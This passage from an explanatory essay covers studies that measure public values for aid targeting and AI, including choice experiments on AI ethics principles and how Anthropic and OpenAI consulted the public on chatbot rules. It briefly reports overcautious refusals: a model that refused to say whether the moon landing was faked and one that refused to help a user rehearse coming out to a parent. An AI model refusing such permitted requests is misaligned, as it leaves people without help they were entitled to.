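Björkegren and colleagues applied the method to PROGRESA, a programme that began in 1997 and paid poor Mexican families about $20 a month if their children attended school and the family saw a doctor regularly. The government randomly chose which villages would start first, so researchers could compare them with villages still waiting. Being indigenous raised a household's priority by a factor of about 1.8. But indigenous households also gained much more from the programme, and after adjusting for this, the researchers found that the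 ranking implied a weight about 16 per cent lower for them than for other households.

That last figure depends on their use of the logarithm of consumption, which makes an extra peso count for more in a poorer household. When they counted all pesos equally, the weight on indigenous households became positive, though still much smaller than the raw ranking suggests. It is therefore safer to conclude that larger gains explain much of these households' priority than that the policy valued them below others.

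The ranking also implied extra weight for poorer, larger and less educated households, and it gave consumption more weight than the households themselves did. Health and schooling made up less than 1 per cent of the programme's implied value, although official documents had stressed both. However, the estimates for those outcomes are imprecise, and the programme barely changed average school attendance.

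Björkegren and colleagues compared these weights with the answers of 429 Mexican residents in 2023. The residents also favoured poorer households, but they gave indigenous households about 7 per cent more weight than others and put more weight on children's health than the policy did. A 2021 survey, reported in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (Blumenstock, Bjorkegren and Knight, 2022), found no clear preference about indigenous households. Its respondents were computer users recruited from an online panel, who may have had little in common with PROGRESA's recipients. The public's answers can't replace those of recipients, as with benefit claimants in the US and UK.

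The implied weights may not reflect the values of PROGRESA's designers, who ranked households before anyone had measured which ones gained most. Like the ferry passengers in Freetown, the designers may have misjudged the effects of their choices. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that policymakers who dislike the implied weights can change the ranking. In VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), they add that a local charity could audit a proposed policy without the government's permission and present the results at a public hearing.

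An audit of Novissi would need evidence of who gained most from the payments. It would also have to treat people without phones carefully. The method would give them a very low weight because they were never paid, even though they went unpaid because of the payment system, not because of a judgement about their worth.

### Which method recipients would choose

No published study seems to have asked aid recipients to choose between targeting methods. *AllotNet* (2026) describes the research on targeting as "largely a literature of error rates". It proposes a model of people's moral judgements about who should get aid, so far tested only on a simulated population. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) cites two earlier studies of whether the people assessed find the methods acceptable, but these don't show what people would give up for a method they preferred.

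*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* compared phone data with a proxy means test and community wealth rankings in Bangladesh. The proxy means test was the most accurate, but phone data was more cost-effective for national programmes, which have to screen very large numbers of households.

Recipients might care about other differences between the methods. *AllotNet* says that community rankings give up some accuracy for legitimacy, but they also require neighbours to discuss who is poor, which many of the Togolese villagers would have hated. Using phone data avoids that discussion, but the resulting decision is hard to understand or dispute. A choice experiment could ask recipients to choose between a method that reaches 47 of the 100 poorest people and one that reaches 39, while varying who learns the result and whether anyone can appeal.

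The researchers would first have to explain how a phone record can indicate poverty. GiveDirectly tried explaining this to recipients in Malawi in October 2024. Recipients found a factual explanation unclear even with pictures, but they understood much better when staff used examples from local life.

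## A choice experiment on AI principles in four countries

The villagers in Togo named their own worries, whereas most AI ethics frameworks start from a list of principles that experts have chosen, such as privacy and fairness. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how much users care about eleven such principles, taken from a review of 84 frameworks. They ran a choice experiment with 829 people: 246 in the United States, 205 in China, 228 in Germany and 150 in Australia.

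### Choosing between lists of principles

Each participant imagined AI being used for either medical diagnosis and treatment, a bank's assessment of their loan application, or teaching. They then made eleven choices, each between two AI systems with four randomly drawn principles apiece. In a medical task, for example, one system might offer privacy, dignity, trust and sustainability, and the other responsibility, transparency, fairness and solidarity. An icon and a few short phrases explained each principle.

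The table summarises those phrases and gives the weights that Carroll and colleagues estimated with the logit formula. The weights show only how much people prefer one principle to another, so solidarity has a weight of zero and the other weights are relative to it.

| Principle | What participants read, in brief | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Respects privacy and keeps user data secure | 0.23 |
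| Justice and fairness | Prevents bias; users can appeal decisions | 0.18 |
| Transparency | Simple explanations; public source code | 0.16 |
| Trust | Predictable and reliable, with internal monitoring | 0.15 |
| Non-maleficence | Puts safety first; avoids even accidental harm | 0.14 |
| Responsibility | Developers accept legal liability for faults | 0.12 |
| Dignity | Preserves human dignity; respects human rights | 0.08 |
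| Beneficence | Does good for users; improves well-being | 0.08 |
| Freedom and autonomy | Seeks consent; protects users from manipulation | 0.05 |
| Sustainability | Protects the environment; saves energy | 0.02 |
| Solidarity | Supports social cohesion and workers' rights | 0 |

The margin of error is about 0.04 either way, so the order from fairness down to responsibility is uncertain. The order also depended on what the AI was used for. Non-maleficence gained 0.15 in medical AI, roughly doubling its weight. Fairness gained 0.11 in loan decisions, where it became the most popular principle. In teaching, people cared somewhat less than average about fairness, non-maleficence and transparency.

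Even so, the principles explain little of what people chose. Across the 9,119 choices, the fitted model typically assigned a probability of about 51 per cent to the system the person picked, hardly better than a coin toss.

The experiment also can't produce the tradeoff rate a designer needs, because each principle was either on a system's list or not. The designers of the X-ray program would learn that patients want a system that puts safety first, but not how many wasted journeys they would accept to avoid a missed case. Participants also had to guess what it meant when a list left out privacy. Some may have assumed the system would leak their data, and others that it would simply obey the law.

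### The 47 per cent with almost no preferences

Carroll and colleagues then used a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar choices and estimates separate weights for each group. A model with four groups fitted the data best.

| Group | Share of participants | Largest weights |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy-centric | 13% | Privacy 1.57, trust 0.53 |
| Balanced moderates | 32% | Fairness 0.59, transparency 0.42 |
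| Ethically disengaged | 47% | Responsibility 0.10 |
| Safety conscious | 8% | Non-maleficence 2.08, responsibility 0.71 |

Privacy ranks first overall largely because of the 13 per cent who care about it intensely. Among the balanced moderates, the largest group with clear preferences, it ranks fourth. A developer who read only the overall ranking would probably overestimate how widespread concern about privacy is.

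For the largest group, only responsibility had a weight clearly different from zero, and that weight was small. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these people trust institutions to oversee AI and don't want to think about the details. They conclude that regulation, certification and legal liability might satisfy almost half of users.

But clicking at random also produces weights near zero. Carroll and colleagues describe only one attention check, which came before the choices began. After adjusting for other differences between participants, they found that about 64 per cent of the Chinese participants belonged to the group with weights near zero, compared with 35 per cent of the Australians. The Chinese participants came from a different survey company, so they may have differed in how carefully they answered as well as in what they wanted. Carroll and colleagues could have tested for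 carelessness by repeating a question, as IDinsight did in Ghana and Kenya.

### Why weights from two countries can't be compared directly

The weights also differed between countries. Each country's weights in the table below are its published differences added to the four-country average. Carroll and colleagues seem to have calculated the weights they print for China by mistakenly adding China's differences to Germany's weights.

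| Principle | United States | Germany | China | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Justice and fairness | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Transparency | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Trust | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Non-maleficence | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Responsibility | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

Carroll and colleagues conclude that Chinese participants gave privacy and non-maleficence a much lower priority than participants in the other countries did. The smaller weights for China don't prove this, because all of a country's weights also shrink if people there answer less consistently.

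Suppose two countries try the X-ray program and researchers estimate these weights, which are invented:

| | Country 1 | Country 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on each missed case | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Weight on each needless referral | −0.01 | −0.005 |
| Needless referrals accepted per missed case avoided | 20 | 20 |
| Share choosing a program with 6 fewer missed cases and equal referrals | 77% | 65% |

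People in Country 1 seem to care twice as much as people in the other country about both missed cases and needless referrals, and more of them choose the safer program. In both countries, choices would split evenly if the safer program made 120 more needless referrals. A designer should therefore set the same threshold in both, which only the ratio of the weights shows.

The two countries differ only in how consistently people answer, which economists call "scale". Hess and Train (2017) define scale by how much people's choices depend on things outside the model, compared with things inside it, so a difference in scale need not mean carelessness. For example, Chinese participants might have been thinking about whether the AI would work well, which none of the eleven principles described directly.

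Australia is the exception when the countries are compared by the ratio of two weights rather than by the weights themselves. Privacy had 2.2 times the weight of fairness in Australia, 1.1 times in the United States, 1.0 in Germany and 0.9 in China. Seven of China's eleven weights, including the one on privacy, were between a third and two-thirds of the four-country average, which is roughly what less consistent answers would produce.

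Scale can't easily explain the results for non-maleficence. Its weight was 2.1 times that of fairness in Australia, 0.9 times in Germany, 0.4 times in the United States and less than 0.1 times in China. These ratios are rough because each country had only 150 to 246 participants, but the gap between Australia and the United States is too large to attribute to chance. Translation can't explain that gap either, since participants in both countries read the same English text.

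Carroll and colleagues tested whether one set of weights could fit all four countries, and found that it couldn't. But differences in either scale or preferences would produce that result. A fuller test finds the multiplier that best lines up one group's weights with another's, then checks whether differences remain. *Taste or Scale?* (2026) demonstrates this test on 1,000 simulated patients and caregivers who had identical preferences but differed in how consistently they answered. The weight on side-effect severity was clearly significant for patients but only marginally so for caregivers, and the test correctly attributed this gap to the difference in consistency.

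*Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis*, by Davis, Burton and Kragt, gives examples of published papers that misread weights in this way. Davis and colleagues warn in an earlier version that a group of respondents can wrongly appear to have no significant preferences, which may have happened with the 47 per cent. Hess and Rose argue that trying to separate scale from preferences is misguided when both vary from person to person. The Moral Machine's country clusters differ mainly in the strength of their preferences, so differences in consistency may explain part of that pattern too.

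### Translated words and missing people

In pilot surveys for *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) found that Americans did not understand "non-maleficence" or "beneficence", so they replaced them with "safety" and "social good". They also dropped "trust" because it was vague and overlapped with other values. In their main survey, 76 per cent of a sample chosen to resemble the US population put safety among the five most important of twelve values. Carroll and colleagues used the term "non-maleficence", and their American participants ranked it only seventh. The unfamiliar word may partly explain the low ranking, although Australian participants ranked it higher.

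Translation changed the labels further. The Chinese heading for non-maleficence means "without malice", though few people would expect a machine to have malice. The German heading means "no harm". The German heading for beneficence is a word for the common good, while the phrases under the English heading were mostly about benefits to the user.

Carroll and colleagues checked the translations by having a second translator turn each one back into English. This catches mistakes, but two accurate translations can still have different associations. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that dignity has no single accepted definition. A German may think of the first article of the country's constitution, which declares human dignity inviolable, while a patient elsewhere may think of being examined by a person instead of a machine. If the two give dignity different weights, they could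 disagree about its importance or could have been judging different things. Concrete descriptions, such as "a doctor will explain the result to you in person", would reduce this problem.

The experiment also missed people who don't take online surveys, including those without internet access. Only 17 of the 228 German participants and 23 of the 205 Chinese participants were 50 or older. None of the four countries is among the world's poorest.

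*Exploring social preferences for health and wellbeing across the digital divide* reports telephone interviews that used questions from an online choice experiment. The researchers found no clear difference between the views of people who were online and those who weren't, but some offline participants found the tasks harder to understand. If such people were added to an online experiment, their answers might be less consistent and their weights smaller. An analyst who took the weights at face value would then conclude that people without internet access cared less about everything.

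### The price of free elections

A study that includes money avoids much of the problem with scale, because researchers can express every preference as a sum of income. Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2026) did this for features of whole societies in *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World*. In spring 2025 they surveyed about 2,000 people online in each of China, India, Mexico, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States, about 1,200 in Argentina and 800 in Singapore. The Chinese and Indian samples were urban.

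Each respondent saw eight pairs of imaginary societies and chose one society from each pair. The societies differed in the respondent's own income, average income, inequality, public health care, whether effort or connections mattered more for success, how often people were afraid to walk alone at night, and whether there were free elections.

In the United States, free elections made people 26.2 percentage points more likely to choose a society. Extra personal income equal to the national average made them 21.0 points more likely to do so. Dividing one by the other gives the price of elections:

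26.2 ÷ 21.0 ≈ 1.25

The average American would therefore give up free elections for a rise in monthly income equal to about 125 per cent of the national average. The table gives this price for all eight countries, along with the price of people feeling safe walking at night on 25 more days in every 100.

| Country | Free elections, % of average monthly income | 25 more safe days in 100, % of average monthly income |
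|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 196 | 50 |
| United States | 125 | 68 |
| Mexico | 104 | 51 |
| South Africa | 96 | 40 |
| Philippines | 78 | 43 |
| India | 58 | 63 |
| Singapore | 43 | 73 |
| China | 26 | 45 |

The highest price for elections is more than seven times the lowest, while the prices for safety differ by less than a factor of two. Each price is a ratio, so it also depends on how strongly respondents reacted to income. Elections raised the probability of choosing a society by about 9 percentage points in China and 10 in India, but Indian respondents reacted much less to income, so the price they put on elections was more than twice as high.

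The exact prices are uncertain. Counting only each person's first choice would put the price at 145 per cent in India and 114 per cent in Singapore. China's would double to 52 per cent, still the lowest. Respondents in China may also have been wary of endorsing elections, although choosing between whole societies reveals less about a person's reasons than answering a direct question does.

Adserà and colleagues next asked how much of the variation in these preferences came from the country people lived in. They used 41 facts about each respondent, such as age, income, religiosity and trust in others, to predict how much that person valued each feature. Country accounted for 53.6 per cent of the explained variation in how much people valued elections, but only 28.3 per cent in how much they valued income and 30.3 per cent in how much they valued safety. Within countries, people who thought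 their fellow citizens were not ready for democracy valued elections less, and people who were more willing to take risks valued safety less.

These percentages probably exaggerate how much country matters. Eight choices are too few to measure one person's preferences, so the researchers compared predicted preferences, which leave out any disagreement between people with the same characteristics. The contrast between elections and the other two goods is more trustworthy than any one of the percentages, because the same method produced all three.

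### Which AI tradeoffs divide countries

If AI follows the same pattern, countries will disagree most about who should control it, and tradeoffs between safety, money and time will mostly divide people within each country. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) offer some support for this in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States to choose between proposals for regulating AI. People in every country leaned towards safety over innovation, although the result for China could have been due to chance. Within countries, people who saw AI as riskier leaned further towards safety.

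Respondents disagreed more about who should be in charge. Those in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred governments to technology companies, while Brazilians slightly preferred the companies and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Respondents in most countries favoured international rules over national ones, but Chinese respondents favoured national rules and Americans were undecided.

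The welfare studies also fit the pattern. Americans and Britons traded speed against wrongful rejections at almost the same rate when speed gains were measured relative to existing waiting times, while claimants and non-claimants in each country disagreed about AI. In Jakesch and colleagues' survey, the American public split almost evenly over whether developers should put fairness or performance first, and liberals favoured fairness more than conservatives did.

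*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) seems to suggest the opposite. Military AI is closely tied to national politics, yet differences between the nine countries studied accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in support for it. This figure isn't comparable with the 53.6 per cent for elections, because it is a share of all the variation in people's answers, including variation that no model could explain. But it shows how poorly nationality can predict an individual's view, even on a political subject.

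What people want from a chatbot may depend on their country and personal background. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that gender, education and cultural region most consistently predicted people's requests. For instance, people with postgraduate degrees asked more often for truthfulness and less often for friendship or politeness.

A company selling the X-ray program in several countries might therefore find that patients disagree about the threshold mainly within each country, for instance because some live next to the clinic and others lose a day's wages to get there. Countries are more likely to differ from one another on whether a health ministry or a foreign company should keep the images. A single setting for each country would deal with the disagreement about who keeps the images, but not the one about the threshold.

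## How AI developers have consulted the public

A company that sells one chatbot worldwide has to choose how the chatbot behaves by default. Anthropic and OpenAI have asked members of the public to help with that choice, so Wein's complaint that hardly anyone asks applies less to chatbots than to health or welfare systems. The two companies have heard from far more people than IDinsight interviewed in Ghana and Kenya, but they have rarely asked anyone to choose between two things they wanted.

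### Rules written by 1,000 Americans

In 2023, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, worked with a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, to train an experimental model on rules from the public. Anthropic itself had written Claude's existing rules, called a constitution, drawing on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults produced an alternative constitution.

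The participants resembled the adult population in age, gender, income and region. However, the researchers excluded anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Only 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, so the filter may have removed a large part of the public.

Participants voted on short statements through Polis, an online platform, choosing "agree", "disagree" or "pass". After 30 votes they could add statements of their own. They cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each, and submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers cut these to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense and requests that a constitution can't fulfil, such as keeping up with current events.

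The researchers then split the voters into two groups with similar opinions and scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' levels of support:

Score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

Each statement's score is the share of one group that supports it multiplied by the share of the other. A statement supported by 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other scores 0.72, while one supported by 98 and 40 per cent scores only 0.39. Group size doesn't affect the score, so a large group can't simply outvote a small one. The researchers accepted statements that scored at least 0.723, which gave them 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution.

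About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version placed more emphasis on objectivity and on making answers accessible to people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, and they did equally well on language and maths tests. On a test of stereotypes, the model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories, including age, race and disability. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, this model explained why it was real, while the other refused to answer.

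The public's rules therefore changed how a model behaved. It is less clear whether the model behaved as the participants wanted, because the researchers had no direct measure of how well a model follows its constitution. Paid raters who chatted with both models found them about equally helpful.

### OpenAI's ranking exercise

OpenAI publishes the rules for its models in a long document, the Model Spec. It changed some of them in February 2025 after pilot studies with about 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, describes a fuller attempt to compare the rules with public preferences. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, around a third of them in the United States and others in countries such as Mexico, India, Kenya and Japan. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

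Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where values differ, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. For each prompt, they ranked four responses and gave their reasons, without reading the Model Spec. OpenAI used language models to write the responses, most of which were designed to reflect different opinions about the best answer.

OpenAI had another language model, the Model Spec Ranker, rank the same responses by applying the company's own rules, the Model Spec. When the ranker was GPT-5 Thinking, participants agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. If agreement means preferring the same response from a pair, choosing at random would give 50 per cent. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

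The 80 per cent figure reflects more than agreement with the rules in OpenAI's Model Spec. Many of the rules are open to interpretation, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had already trained the ranker on human preference data. The ranker may have favoured some responses because people usually like them, whatever the rules required.

A follow-up study, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), gives some reason to suspect this. It scored the original responses against criteria that participants had written or rated, and these scores matched the participants' combined ranking on only about 60 per cent of pairs. The two percentages may not measure agreement in the same way, but it would be odd if OpenAI's rules captured people's preferences better than their own criteria did. Running the ranker without the Model Spec would show how much the rules contributed.

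OpenAI looked for changes to the rules that would reduce the disagreements. In one approach, a model generated changes and tested whether they brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the answers and proposed changes, and a model checked these against participants' written reasons. The researcher noticed things the automated approach missed, such as that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs that a user was suicidal.

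Some proposals only clarified the intent of existing rules, while others changed a principle. OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed some and rejected others "based on principle or feasibility". It was less willing to change rules that users and developers can't override. One worry was that more permissive rules could allow mass political manipulation, a danger people can't see when they rank answers to a single prompt.

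OpenAI also admits that participants judged responses "without weighing tradeoffs between principles". For instance, someone might approve of a chatbot that writes erotica without thinking about children's safety or users who come to rely on it emotionally. OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals to check that it had understood their views.

The follow-up came closer to asking about tradeoffs, because it used participants' ratings of individual criteria on a scale from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). But a participant could give every criterion a 10. If each participant had been given 20 points to divide among the criteria, they would have had to give less to some in order to give more to others. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the criteria for a good response included both avoiding religious commentary and explaining the Islamic context.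 Hitzig and colleagues reduced each list to at most four compatible criteria, and warn that this favours the dominant views in the group.

### Interviews with users and surveys of the public

In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by Claude. Its report *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, says that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Claude asked them what they would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had brought them closer to that, and how AI might develop in ways that went against their values. Anthropic then used Claude to sort the answers into categories.

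The most common hope, held by 19 per cent of people, was to do better work by handing routine tasks to AI. Another 14 per cent wanted help with personal growth, and 11 per cent wanted more time for family and leisure. People worried most about unreliable answers (27 per cent), jobs and the economy (22 per cent) and losing human control over decisions (22 per cent). Twelve per cent worried that AI was too restricted, while 11 per cent worried that it was too permissive or agreeable.

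The table shows how the answers differed between some of the regions.

| Region | Interviews (approximate) | Not positive about AI | Worried about jobs and the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 23,000 | 34.5% | 24.6% |
| Western Europe | 15,000 | 35.6% | 22.5% |
| East Asia | 10,000 | 34.5% | 21.9% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 8,000 | 26.3% | 18.5% |
| South Asia | 5,000 | 30.8% | 21.5% |
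| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2,000 | 24.2% | 18.2% |

Anthropic describes the people in the third column as negative about AI, but the column also seems to include those who were neutral. Western Europeans worried more than others about surveillance and privacy (17 per cent, against 7 per cent in East Asia). East Asians worried more about losing the ability to think for themselves. The optimism in poorer regions may partly reflect who has a Claude account there, since early users of a technology tend to be enthusiasts. Anthropic says the interviews inform how it builds Claude, but it doesn't name a specific change to the model.

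In June, Anthropic (2026) also published a survey of 51,993 Americans, which the polling company YouGov had carried out online the previous November and December. Among respondents who did not use AI, 70 per cent worried about job losses, compared with 54 per cent of those who used it at work every day, so a survey of users alone would have understated this worry. Only 15 per cent of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. Anthropic reported no change to Claude as a result and instead pointed to its policy proposals, which include mandatory independent safety tests for the most advanced models.

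The Collective Intelligence Project runs a series of international surveys called the Global Dialogues, in which people answer questions and vote on one another's answers. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries.

The sixth round was about AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, about eight in ten people wanted agents to ask permission before high-stakes actions such as moving money, even if this made them slower. Participants in Asia tended to trust AI companies more and governments less, while Europeans tended to do the opposite. The organisation passed these findings to a forum on AI agents that involves Meta, PayPal and other companies, but it doesn't report that any of them changed a product.

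In an eighth round, 1,041 people in 64 countries considered how to share the wealth that AI creates. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports that 52 per cent preferred a society that guaranteed everyone a job, while 39 per cent preferred one that guaranteed an income. The gap was narrower in North America, at 47 to 41 per cent. People in wealthier regions preferred shorter hours to higher earnings, while those in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa preferred higher earnings. The most common reason for sharing AI's wealth was that AI is built on shared human knowledge, but half the participants in the Middle East and North Africa saw sharing as compensation for lost jobs.

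### Who was missing and what people gave up

All of these exercises relied on people who were already online. Four-fifths of the people IDinsight interviewed in Ghana could not read and write, so they could hardly have taken part. Some poor people took part in Anthropic's interviews, including an entrepreneur in Nigeria who said "I live hand to mouth, zero savings". But a translator who had lost work to Claude could not have been interviewed without a Claude account.

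The Collective Intelligence Project describes its participants in the 2025 index as "a representative sample of the globe". But according to its report on the eighth round, it recruited people through Prolific, the website used in the welfare studies, and 67 per cent of them were under 35. Online recruitment is not necessary; Afrobarometer, for example, interviews people across Africa face to face.

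Most of the questions also let people endorse conflicting values without choosing between them. The statements that Huang and colleagues supplied to start the voting on Polis included one against any censorship, even of offensive content, and another against AI saying racist or sexist things. A participant could agree with both, but a chatbot asked for a racist joke can follow only one. The researchers acknowledge that they left such conflicts to the model. They also found little polarisation among the participants and took it as a sign of common ground, but people agree more easily when they do not have to give anything up.

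In the interviews with Claude users, people who valued AI's emotional support were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. Here too, the standard questions did not cover how much of that support they would give up to reduce the danger. In the American survey, respondents could choose only three of the proposed ways to make AI benefit humanity, so they had to prioritize. Forty-four per cent chose putting safety before growth, but this does not show how much growth they would sacrifice.

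OpenAI's rankings forced people to choose, since moving one response up moved another down. But the responses differed in length, tone and content at once, so a ranking can't show which of these qualities a person gave up to get another. The question about AI agents came closest to posing a real tradeoff, but people's answers may depend on the length of the delay, since someone might wait a minute for a safer payment but not a day. To find the rate at which people trade delay for safety, researchers would have to vary both the delay and the chance of a mistake.

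The exercises did little to check whether people's answers were consistent. In the closest thing to a test, Hitzig and colleagues brought back 685 of OpenAI's original participants and recruited 297 new people. For 140 of the prompts, both groups ranked the most popular original response alongside two rewritten versions of it. In each group, people preferred the response that scored better on the original criteria a little over 60 per cent of the time, so the criteria partly reflect the preferences of people who didn't write them. But only one of each prompt's four original responses appeared again, so the result can't show whether anyone would give the same ranking twice. Asking the returning participants to re-rank a few of the original sets of four would have tested that with little extra work.

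Two questions in the eighth Global Dialogue show why such checks matter. If AI automated many jobs, 57 per cent of participants would want free public services for their community and 10 per cent would want cash. But when asked how a global AI fund should deliver its help, 67 per cent chose cash and 9 per cent chose government grants or better public services. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust governments to provide them. That is plausible, since 56 per cent distrusted their government. People may also have different expectations of a global fund, or may have reacted to the wording. A survey with only one of these questions would have found a clear majority for either services or cash, depending on which question it used.

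### Why developers keep the final say

Neither company promised in advance to follow the results in its products. In Coyne's terms, the participants provided evidence but had no authority to decide. The 2023 constitution came closest to giving them authority, because their votes determined which rules went into a model, but the researchers chose the cut-off and the model was an experiment.

OpenAI gives several reasons for reviewing the public's proposals internally. A rule that seems harmless in one conversation may do damage across millions. A rule may also depend on what a user intends, which a model may be unable to tell. Any change also has to fit with OpenAI's safety policy and product plans. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose a change and that staff from across the company approve the final version. Public feedback is one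 of several things they consider.

These are good reasons for OpenAI not to be bound by this sample. A thousand people who can read English have no mandate to loosen rules that affect everyone, and the exercise did not show them the wider risks. But OpenAI could give the same reasons for overruling a much better sample, as long as it alone decides what counts as a risk. It also has its own interests. One of the three goals in the Model Spec is to "maintain OpenAI's license to operate", which may lead the company to avoid controversy that the public would accept.

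A developer could give up some control by ruling out any options it considers unsafe, publishing the rest, and committing to whichever one a representative sample preferred. Default settings for tone or political topics would be a sensible place to start. OpenAI has at least disclosed that it turned down some proposals, so outsiders can dispute its reasons.

Anthropic writes that AI's direction "should not be set only by the companies building it". But it presents its surveys as a way for companies to understand the public's hopes and concerns, which leaves the decisions with the companies. When a company says only that interviews inform its work, outsiders can't tell whether it has ignored the interviews.

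### What people mean by a truthful chatbot

Even a developer who wanted to do exactly what the public asked would have to work out what people meant. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed short answers in which 1,500 people across 75 countries described in their own words how an AI model should always behave. Forty-nine per cent asked for truthfulness, and fewer than a quarter asked for any other single quality.

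People meant different things when they asked for the truth. Some wanted claims backed by reliable sources or expert consensus. Others wanted every side of an argument so they could decide for themselves, and a few wanted facts they thought political correctness was hiding. A chatbot that followed the experts on a disputed subject would disappoint someone who distrusts experts.

Other requests conflicted with each other. Of the 15 per cent who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 57 per cent wanted it to and 33 per cent didn't. Of those who mentioned safety restrictions, 65 per cent were in favour and 23 per cent were against. One opponent of the restrictions said a model had refused to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent. Many people also attached conditions, such as allowing harsh language only if the user asks for it. People can't express such conditions if they can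 only pick the better of two responses.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also checked 50 conversations between participants and chatbots. Twelve contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases the user preferred the response with the most mistakes. Two cases are weak evidence, but people can't reward accuracy that they can't check. Kenyan households had the same difficulty choosing between springs because they couldn't see the bacteria. Training a model on such choices could make it less truthful, even though truthfulness is what people request most often.

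These results show which qualities came to mind when respondents wrote a few sentences, not how much each quality matters to them. Two people who sorted a sample of the answers into categories agreed only moderately. The respondents were English-speaking online workers, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale concede that coverage of Africa and South America was limited.

### Comparing Claude's values with national surveys

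Claude already takes positions on moral questions, and its users might have chosen different ones. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) compares Claude's positions with answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about subjects such as religion, family and politics. Pourdavood chose 55 questions on which countries disagree most and asked Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, each one five times.

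Claude's answers were most similar to those of Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand, with correlations of about 0.85. They were least similar to Libya's, at 0.28. The United States ranked fourteenth, at 0.77, although Anthropic is an American company.

On 31 of the 47 questions with enough data, Claude's answer was outside the range of all 90 countries' averages. For instance, Claude rated homosexuality 10 out of 10 for being justifiable, while the highest national average was 9.02. Pourdavood concludes that Claude holds positions that no human population holds. This sounds more extreme than it is, because it compares one respondent with averages. If 90 per cent of a country's people answered 10 and the rest answered 1, the average would be 9.1, so an answer of 10 would be above the average even though most people there gave it. Pourdavood acknowledges that the ends of the scales may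 exaggerate the result. The gap is harder to dismiss on other questions, such as whether the army should take over when a government is incompetent. Claude gave this idea the lowest possible score, 1 on an 11-point scale, and no country averaged below 2.87.

Pourdavood also turned the questions into requests for advice. In one, a father from a traditional family asks what to do after his 19-year-old son tells him he is gay. Each request went to Claude once without a location and again with an opening line saying the user was writing from one of twelve countries, such as Sweden, Bangladesh or Egypt. For the countries with survey data, the position behind the advice stayed the same in three-quarters of cases. When it changed, it moved towards the country's values 60 per cent of the time. Another copy of Claude judged the advice, but a human who checked 40 of its judgements agreed with nearly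 all.

Pourdavood suspects that Claude's constitution is responsible, because a rule such as "choose the least discriminatory response" always favours the answer at the end of a scale. The study can't confirm this, because it tested no other company's models and Claude's training data could have had the same effect. More consultation with Americans would probably not bring Claude closer to Libyan or Pakistani opinion, and it isn't obvious that Anthropic should want Claude to be closer on every question. For example, few people would want a chatbot to approve of beating children because many parents in the user's country approve of it.

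Changing the advice to match national opinion would also treat users as typical of their country, which many are not. A father who asks a chatbot how to respond to his gay son may already doubt his neighbours' views. A user's country is a better guide to the laws and family pressures they face than to their views. Claude could warn the father that his country prosecutes gay men and still advise him to support his son.

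## Combining people's answers into one rule

When AI companies consulted the public about their chatbots, the companies themselves decided how to turn conflicting answers into rules. 412 Food Rescue, a food charity in Pittsburgh, let the people involved do much of this work. The charity matches surplus food from shops and canteens with organisations such as food pantries and shelters, and volunteers deliver it. Staff dispatchers chose the recipients by hand, each handling over 100 donations on a busy day. They often chose whichever recipient was convenient, and a fifth of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. Sending more food to poor areas would help the people who need it most, but volunteers might have to drive further.

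### Models that vote on food donations

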